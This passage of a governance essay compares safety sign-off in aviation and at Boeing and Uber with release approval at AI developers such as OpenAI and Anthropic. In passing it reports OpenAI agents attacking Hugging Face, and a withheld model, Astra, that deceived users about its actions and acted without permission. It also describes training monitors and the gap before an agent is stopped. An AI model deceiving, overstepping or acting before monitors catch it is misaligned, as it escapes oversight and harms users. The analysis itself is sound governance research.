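Captains and dispatchers do rather badly on the five tests of independence. The airline hires them, pays them and can dismiss them. Under the FAA's advice, dispatchers may even handle crew scheduling and customer service, as long as these tasks do not interfere with controlling flights. The FAA also advises airlines to separate business management clearly from operational control and to stop marketing or financial motives from overriding safety, but it describes this as only one acceptable way to comply. The signers' real protection is that the job requires a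 licence and nobody else can lawfully make the decision for them. An airline that sacks a stubborn dispatcher has to hire another licensed dispatcher with the same legal duty.

### What a second signature adds

The FAA says joint responsibility is meant to reduce errors. It reduces them less if the two signers tend to make the same mistakes.

If each signer wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsafe flights and their errors are independent, both will pass the same unsafe flight 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the second signer just copies the first, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Requiring two independent signatures also delays more safe flights, because either signer can hold a flight. If each wrongly holds 5 per cent of safe flights, both will pass a safe flight 90.25 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), and the other 9.75 per cent will be held.

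Here is what that means for 10,000 planned flights, of which 100 are unsafe (again, the numbers are invented):

| Arrangement | Unsafe flights that leave | Safe flights held |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 10 | 495 |
| Two independent signers | 1 | 965 |
| Second signer copies the first half the time | 5.5 | 730 |
| Second signer always copies | 10 | 495 |

If the second signer copies the first only one time in ten, unsafe departures nearly double, from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

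Two signers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose a bad forecast hides the danger from both signers in 5 of the 100 unsafe flights, and each independently misses another 5 of the remaining 95. Each still passes 10 unsafe flights, as before, but both now pass the same flight in just over 5 cases, because neither can catch the 5 with the bad forecast. The airline system has this weakness because the captain gets much of the weather information from the dispatcher, although the captain also sees the aircraft and the sky before leaving.

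In the table, a second independent signer stops 9 more unsafe flights and delays 470 more safe ones, or about 52 needless delays for each additional unsafe flight stopped. An airline can easily accept that ratio if the danger is a crash, because a delay does far less harm.

### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Commercial pressure can still reach the people who sign off on safety. The clearest documented case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reports in *Anacapa Island, California* (2002) that all 88 people on board died.

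As the plane climbed, its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps keep an aircraft level, stopped responding. The pilots realised the control system had jammed, but the NTSB found that neither they nor the airline's maintenance staff could work out why. The pilots decided to divert to Los Angeles. The NTSB concluded that the airline's dispatch staff appeared to have tried to influence the pilots to continue to San Francisco instead.

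A dispatcher is supposed to cancel or reroute a flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it is unsafe. On Flight 261, the dispatch staff seem to have argued for keeping to the schedule. The NTSB recommended that the FAA tell airlines not to suggest continuing a flight for scheduling reasons. It also wanted pilots to resist such pressure, as AVweb's *NTSB Releases Flight 261 Recommendations* reported. In 2010, ten years after the crash, the FAA published advice on separating business management from operational control, citing the accident as background.

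The crash was caused by a badly worn jackscrew, the long threaded rod that moves the stabiliser, and not by the pressure on the captain, who chose Los Angeles despite it. The NTSB blamed the wear on too little greasing. The airline had lengthened the interval between greasings with the FAA's approval. Longer intervals keep aircraft flying and earning, so money may well have mattered more in that decision than in the radio conversation, though the decision looked like routine maintenance planning.

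Even acting honestly, the captain and dispatcher who released the flight from Puerto Vallarta could not have caught the worn part, because both relied on the same maintenance system, much as both signers relied on the same forecast in the worked example. Joint release protects well against a captain or dispatcher who misjudges that day's flight, but very little against a mistake that managers made years earlier and that neither signer can see.

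### What AI developers can copy

An AI developer could adopt much of the airline system by changing its own policy. It could name the people who hold each post and publish their duties. It could require a research lead and a safety officer to agree that a release is safe before they sign it, and forbid either to delegate the decision. The chief executive could still cancel a launch but no longer order one. A signature could also expire when the model gains internet access or new tools, as a dispatch release does when an aircraft has been on the ground too long.

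The safety officer would need separate evidence. In the example of model M, the head of safety relied on the research lead's two-page summary, which is close to the bottom row of the table. A second signer who runs different tests, or pays outsiders to run them, is far more useful than one who reads the first signer's report carefully.

The right number of signatures depends on how often releases are dangerous. In the earlier worked example, a release was worth 100 and an accident caused a loss of 2,000. Stopping a release that would certainly cause an accident therefore saves 1,900, and wrongly blocking a safe one loses 100, so a second signer is worthwhile if they block fewer than 19 safe releases for each dangerous one they catch. With the error rates above, this requires more than about 2.7 per cent of releases to be unsafe. At 1 per cent a second signer would do more harm than good,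 and at 10 per cent the case for one is strong. If a refusal only delays a safe release, it loses less than 100 and the second signer is easier to justify.

Airlines can also let the person who signs off on a flight make the final decision, because another flight usually leaves later that day. An AI developer might lose months of work to one overcautious refusal. This is a reason for AI companies to allow appeals, even though no airline executive can overrule a captain who refuses to depart.

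The standards are much harder to copy. A dispatcher who wonders whether Denver needs an alternate airport can look up the minimums, a 2,000-foot ceiling and 3 miles of visibility. An AI safety officer has no comparable figure for how many successful attempts to get round a model's refusals are too many. A developer can choose its own figure, but it can also change that figure the week before a launch, whereas an airline has to follow the FAA's.

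There is also no licensed profession for declaring AI models safe, so a developer that loses patience with its safety officer can replace them with anyone it likes, including somebody from the product team. A licence gives airline staff a qualification and a legal duty that do not come from their employer, though it does not guarantee good judgement.

Airlines also learn faster than AI developers. A large airline releases hundreds or thousands of flights a day, so it can find weak spots in its procedures from near misses and staff reports long before a crash. At the pace Gomez and colleagues cite, roughly one major model every 110 days, a developer with one unsafe model in ten would encounter an unsafe one about every three years. Collecting 30 such cases would take some 90 years, and 30 is barely enough to tell a signer who misses 10 per cent of unsafe models from one who misses 30 per cent.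 The developer would have to test its signers another way, for instance by giving them models with deliberately planted faults.

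## Who approves training and release at AI developers

AI developers choose who must approve training and release, whereas American aviation law specifies who must sign before a flight can leave. Developers name these approvers in their safety frameworks, with varying clarity. OpenAI's chief executive makes management's final decision on a release, while Anthropic's chief executive shares that decision with one other officer.

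### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

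A release goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and sets out the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed one, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
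4. The group recommends deployment, asks for further tests or proposes stricter conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The board of directors can review the decision and reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The framework explicitly allows the leadership to decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or their designee appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that the framework does not identify the members, so an outsider cannot tell from it how many of them also work on products.

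The group also recommends changes to the framework, and the chief executive decides whether to make them. The person who applies the standard can therefore also change it, subject to the board. The framework already allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

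OpenAI's procedure covers public releases, AI agents that it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It covers training less directly. If OpenAI forecasts a severe risk before release, it picks a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and puts that through the procedure. By then the training run is under way, and much of the money for it may already be spent.

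A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It names the companies responsible, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. It says that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved" for further development and internal use, and refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for who gives that approval.

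### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from AI sabotage or automated research than models in earlier reports.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report, which other staff criticise. Both the draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body of trustees.

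The officer also approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure its implementation has enough resources, receives reports of violations and decides what the policy means when it is unclear. OpenAI's advisory group can do much less. If both signatures are necessary, as the wording suggests, either signer can block a plan.

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If the chief executive insists, the officer cannot cite anything as definite as an airline dispatcher's duty to cancel an unsafe flight.

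The officer may also be closely involved in developing the models. In 2024 *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. A co-founder can probably stand up to a chief executive better than a hired compliance manager could, but a chief science officer also has a strong interest in the models turning out well.

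Developers release major models so often that some will come out between Risk Reports. Anthropic therefore promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a riskier internal model, it allows itself 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. The officer may well have approved the internal use beforehand, but outsiders can read the reasoning only later.

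#### What version 3 changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied particular capabilities to particular safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company had to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3, released in February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks.

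The new rule gives the two signers a harder job and more freedom. Under the old rule, a colleague could in principle show that a required safeguard was missing. Now the colleague has to show that the signers misjudged the balance between the risk of a catastrophe and, for example, the value of Anthropic's safety research, which is far more open to dispute.

Version 3 adds a check on what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, in which the signers conclude that AI in general is dangerous but that Anthropic's models add little to a danger already created by others. If this analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic can also use the reports to signal that it finds the industry's risk unacceptably high even as it decides to proceed.

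Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress, and also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

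Anthropic says version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, allowed the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model of that very high capability and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, another outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

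Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, but the board has to approve them after consulting the trust. On this point, Anthropic does a little better than OpenAI at separating the people who apply the standard from those who set it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 framework, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council will review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. A committee is harder for one executive to pressure than an individual is. But the quoted wording doesn't specify which council acts in a given case, and approving a response plan doesn't necessarily mean approving the launch.

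Meta's framework of February 2025 had a leadership team decide whether to approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, left the decision to executive officers or their delegates. In 2025 xAI planned to give each main category of risk an owner, which is useful but does not necessarily give the owner the power to refuse a launch.

The table shows the four powers at each company. OpenAI's entry under "Stop" was added recently, after the Hugging Face breach. Where a cell is empty, someone at the company may still hold that power.

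| Company | Advise | Approve | Veto or reverse | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board may reverse | Safety, security and research teams, after the most serious alerts |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and, in some cases, outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk plays a major role | In effect, anyone whose approval is necessary | |
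| Google DeepMind | | One or more internal councils, for the response plan | | |
| Meta | Research and product teams | A leadership team | | |
| Microsoft | | Executive officers or their delegates | | |
| xAI | Owners of particular risks | | | |

### Grading the written commitments

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, published a much more detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework, they scored every criterion, quoted the passage behind the score and suggested an improvement.

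The scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and a company could have scored 75 by adopting what other developers had already written down.

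The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. On internal audit, seven of the 12 developers scored 0 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

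These grades are for written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. The researchers acknowledge this. They add that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that the scoring involved judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

A developer can also score highly with weak separation. Anthropic earned its 75 per cent for describing the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which its chief science officer had taken on in 2024. As with chief risk officers at banks, the holder's standing may matter more than the post. OpenAI is clear that its chief executive decides, which leaves the decision with commercial leadership.

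### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before release. Two disputes about the board show how a company can fail to get a required approval without anyone overruling the approvers.

In late 2022, Microsoft ran a trial of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the trial had used an early version of GPT-4 without approval from Microsoft's joint board with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that they had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

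The second concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster successor released in 2023. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the model needed to go to the board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this. It is unclear from the story whether Altman misled her or misunderstood something he had heard.

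Both disputes were about whether the procedure applied. The strength of an approval requirement depends on the rule for when it applies, and when a project is rushed, the people running it tend to interpret that rule themselves. OpenAI has since dealt with part of the problem, because its framework leaves ambiguous cases to the Safety Advisory Group, the only point on which the group makes a "final determination". The group would have been the right body to answer Murati's question, but the leadership's general power to decide without the group weakens this protection.

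### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI changed its procedures again after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach.

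The clearest change is in the power to stop training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during both. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

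The teams only have to show that they cannot be sure nothing has gone wrong, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Like the duty engineer who cut off access to M, they do not need a decision from the chief executive first. The rule is somewhat weak because OpenAI "expects" a pause rather than requiring one. OpenAI also aims to raise the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity, so an agent could have about an hour before anybody stops it, which is a long time for a computer.

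OpenAI's standards lagged behind its models. Its April 2025 framework said that the company expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, it still described the update as future work.

It is unclear who ordered the August slowdown. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that OpenAI had not said. In July the company had broken up its Preparedness team, which was most closely associated with such judgements, and given biological and cyber risks separate owners. It is also unclear who approved the restart. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the largest run resumed on 28 August, while OpenAI held back some smaller experiments. Somebody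 had to judge that the safeguards were now good enough, which was as much a safety sign-off as approving a launch, and arguably a harder one because the company had already lost weeks of work.

#### Safety cases for training

In September OpenAI proposed a more formal basis for such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that the company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of an activity are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases of this kind. OpenAI described a full safety case as an aspiration and was still writing the framework to put the practice into effect.

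The proposal brings the check forward to training, when a refusal would waste less money and work. It also gives a sceptical signer an argument to challenge. A two-page summary like the one for M can contain just the claim that the tests went well, whereas a safety case must also contain an argument that good test results mean the model is safe. Someone still has to decide whether the argument succeeds, and it will matter whether that person also wants the run to continue.

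By November OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It identifies the reviewers only as "we", and says that their decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. If "may" means that the group sees only some of the decisions, then OpenAI has added safety reviews without guaranteeing that the group will be consulted on each one.

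On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine models during training and internal use alongside OpenAI's own safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These agreements could greatly improve the evidence available to the person signing off, but the assessors only report their findings, and OpenAI still makes the decision.

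### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model less than a month old. Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the model was pulled in a Wall Street Journal interview, which thezvi quotes at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

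Jain explained the decision and Altman defended it, but neither said who made it. Under OpenAI's framework, that would be Altman or someone he had designated. The decision may also never have gone through the framework, because deception and overstepping are not among the three capabilities it tracks. The framework deals with them mainly as ways a model with one of those capabilities could do severe harm, so a model that deceives and oversteps without posing that risk might pass.

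Altman described the decision as "normal course", saying the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, there were both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back, since customers don't want software that lies about what it has done. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by doing so, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and hoped to train later models from the same base. The case shows that safety staff could bring bad news and that the company acted on it, but not what would have happened if the model had been popular with customers and dangerous to people who didn't use it.

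### Anthropic's postponements

Anthropic went further two months later. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). He wrote that the company's safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

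The company also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related projects. It planned to test a 14-day wait before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, says Anthropic described the training delay as unrelated to any safety incidents.

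These decisions cover three of the points at which a developer can require sign-off: training, internal use and public release. Amodei announced them, and under Anthropic's policy he and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and deployment together. The press reports credit the company and Amodei, and do not say whether the officer demanded the pause or simply agreed to it.

Anthropic's pause looks more costly commercially than OpenAI's, because it held back several launches and a whole generation of training. The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier, in the largest flotation in history, so it now had outside shareholders who might dislike a delay, but it had already sold them the shares, so a delay could no longer affect the sale.

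### What the executives' restraint proves

OpenAI under Altman and Anthropic under Amodei both held back products, and there is no public sign that a separate safety officer forced either company to do so. Both cases count against a crude version of the argument for separation, that commercial leaders will release anything they can sell.

They are much weaker evidence of whether executives stop soon enough. In the earlier example, where a release earned 100 and an accident cost the company 200 and everybody together 2,000, the chief executive would stop at a 50 per cent chance of an accident, while a safety officer who counted all the harm would stop at 5 per cent. Suppose a developer considers ten models, whose chances of an accident are 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 20, 30, 60 and 70 per cent. The chief executive would hold back two and could fairly claim to have put safety before revenue, although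 the safety officer would have held back six.

The officer and the chief executive disagree on four models, whose accident probabilities add up to 0.7. The company expects to gain 260 from releasing them (400 − 200 × 0.7), but counting all the harm, the expected result is a loss of 1,000 (400 − 2,000 × 0.7). To outsiders, these four releases look like ordinary launches, and most of them will go well. The two refusals make the news, although the officer and the chief executive would have agreed on both.

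The episodes offer some support for leaving considerable power with the chief executive. Amodei could move more than 100 people to safety work and reschedule a training run. A safety officer with only a veto could have blocked a launch but not funded the missing safeguards. This supports having an accountable executive, which is compatible with a separate veto, as airlines show.

An executive who can pause alone can usually also resume alone, and the pressure to resume grows as rivals catch up. The two chief executives seem to recognise this, since they would have less need for the rules they propose if they expected their own restraint to last whatever competitors did. Amodei has proposed a law that would lengthen the 14-day wait to between 60 and 90 days, Entrepreneur reports. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate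 safeguards before their models pass set limits. OpenAI complains that it lost ground because of its own pause, while it could not tell whether other laboratories were being as careful, according to InfoCom.

A release that the safety staff opposed and the chief executive approved would be better evidence about whether separation is needed than pauses that everyone supported. OpenAI already records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation on a model. If the company published each recommendation with the final decision, outsiders could count how often the two differed and later check which was right.

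## To whom the safety staff report

Even if OpenAI published its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, outsiders would not learn of objections that staff dropped before the group met. One of the many reasons people drop objections is the reporting line, the chain of managers who decide a person's tasks, pay, promotion and dismissal.

### How a veto weakens before anyone uses it

Suppose the head of safety in the example of model M reports to the head of research, who wants M out by June. The head of research cannot overrule a veto but has many other ways to affect it. In the spring, the head of research decides how many testers the safety team gets. The launch date goes into the calendar before testing begins, so any fault the testers find will look like a delay. Nobody thinks to invite the safety team to a meeting where researchers discuss some odd behaviour during training. In December,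 the head of research ranks all the managers for pay and rates the head of safety as capable but slow. A well-meaning manager might do all of this without ever overruling a veto.

Staffing and deadlines alone can greatly reduce the chance that testers find a dangerous fault. Suppose a full team would take 20 days on average to find such a fault in M, with the same chance of success each day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/20). Half a team works at half the speed.

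| Time for testing | Full team finds the fault | Half a team finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 36% | 20% |
| 20 days | 63% | 39% |
| 60 days | 95% | 78% |

The top row is plausible. Unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) said that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. If a manager gives half a team nine days, the team will miss M's fault four times in five, even though the veto formally remains in place. If the head of safety also ignores half of the awkward findings to protect next year's budget, the fault leads to a refusal only one time in ten.

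### Boeing's delegated certification

The best-documented case of this problem is at Boeing, where the company's own engineers approve parts of its aircraft on behalf of the government. The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so American law allows it to delegate some of the checking. For decades it appointed individual engineers who worked for the manufacturers but dealt directly with FAA specialists. Under a newer system, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises the company as a whole, which then runs a unit of approvers. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009.

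An approval goes through these steps:

1. Boeing and the FAA agree on a manual that sets out which approvals the unit may give.
2. For each new aircraft, Boeing writes plans for showing that the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which approvals to keep for itself.
3. Boeing's design engineers carry out the analysis or the test.
4. A member of the unit with the right specialism checks the work and, if it complies, approves it for the FAA.
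5. An FAA office supervises the unit and can take work back.

Unit members therefore hold a state-backed power of approval, while the company seeking approval pays their salaries. The unit had more than 1,000 members while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen staff.

#### Pressure before the accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know this.

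The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators, reported in October 2019 that it had seen signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit who worked on the MAX. The House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites a survey that Boeing ran among unit members in 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the aircraft. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that several unit members knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic, but did not tell the FAA about it.

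The clearest finding about the reporting line itself concerns a different aircraft, the 787. In August 2020 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $1.25 million over its factory in South Carolina. It alleged that Boeing had placed unit members under managers from outside the unit between 2017 and 2019, and that at least four of these managers had pressured the members or interfered with their work. In 2021 the transport department's inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not do enough to keep its members independent.

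Some inquiries blamed delegation, but an advisory committee to the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and worth improving rather than scrapping. There is also stronger evidence of pressure and silence on the MAX than of anyone signing against their own judgement. Some engineers who approved work on MCAS may have thought it safe because they accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within seconds. A better reporting line would have helped those engineers only if it had also given them the simulator result.

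#### The 2020 law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed the terms:

- The FAA has to approve each engineer whom Boeing picks for the unit.
- Unit members can talk to the FAA directly, and the FAA assigns them safety advisers.
- A supervisor who interferes with a member's work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. Interference covers threats and harassment, and also giving members other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA.
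- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can take over a critical function without a command from the pilots, as MCAS did.
- Employees of aircraft manufacturers gained legal protection as whistleblowers.

Counting conflicting duties as interference was shrewd, because a manager can weaken an engineer's sign-off without openly pressuring them, by assigning so much design work that they have no time to check anything. However, the law left members' pay under Boeing's control.

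The Act also required a panel of experts to review how such units worked. The panel went through more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. By then Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom the company lays off first. It also found that senior managers and the rest of the staff saw Boeing's safety culture very differently, and that employees doubted they could report problems without suffering for it.

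Five years after the first crash, and three years after the new law, the pay and job security of the people signing for the FAA still depended partly on Boeing's managers. Boeing had improved its structure, but many staff still did not believe they were safe, which is some evidence against expecting too much from Hopkins's advice to change the structure first.

#### Delegation in 2026

Pressure on the unit's members also continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations around the time a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pushed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

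The FAA has nevertheless continued the delegation, renewing Boeing's authorisation for three years from 1 June 2025. It has been more careful with airworthiness certificates, which each finished aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took over issuing these for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks with the FAA.

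This rota is a fairly good experiment, because the same factories build the same aircraft every week and only the employer of the person who signs changes. If FAA inspectors regularly held back more aircraft in their weeks than Boeing's inspectors did in theirs, the most likely explanation would be the difference in employer, though Boeing could skew the comparison by finishing its problem aircraft in its own weeks. An AI developer could similarly alternate inside and outside reviewers, but it releases too few models to get an answer soon.

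### Uber's self-driving unit

Boeing's large safety staff had a flawed reporting line, while Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had almost no reporting line for safety. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the unit's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The Uber car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as one, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause in its 2019 report on the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

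The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no corporate safety division and no dedicated safety manager responsible for assessing risks. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. In late 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Each decision had a sensible engineering or business reason that somebody might have defended to a safety manager, but Uber had no such manager to assess how the decisions would work together.

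Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations at Uber's self-driving unit, warned its senior executives in an email, made public months later, that the cars were having far too many collisions and near misses and that Uber should run fewer cars. Because the unit had no safety division, he could warn only the people in charge of the programme, who were working towards a driverless taxi service. Miller had no veto, and it is hard to say whether a safety chief with one would have acted on the warning within five days.

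Uber took its cars off the road and resumed small-scale testing that December. It put a second person back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed the software so that it braked sooner. It also hired a head of safety from the federal road safety agency, gave staff a way to report concerns anonymously and began building a safety management system like those in aviation. The NTSB welcomed these changes and recommended that Uber complete the system.

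Nobody can tell how much the new safety organisation contributed, because Uber fixed the braking and the staffing at the same time. Uber also agreed to sell the unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020, only two years after testing resumed. The case is more useful as a warning, because Uber was developing an AI system that could kill people and had engineers, lawyers and test managers who all thought about safety, but nobody whose job was to combine their work.

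### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has always had plenty of safety staff in that sense, but it has moved them around so often that whom they report to has changed several times since 2024.

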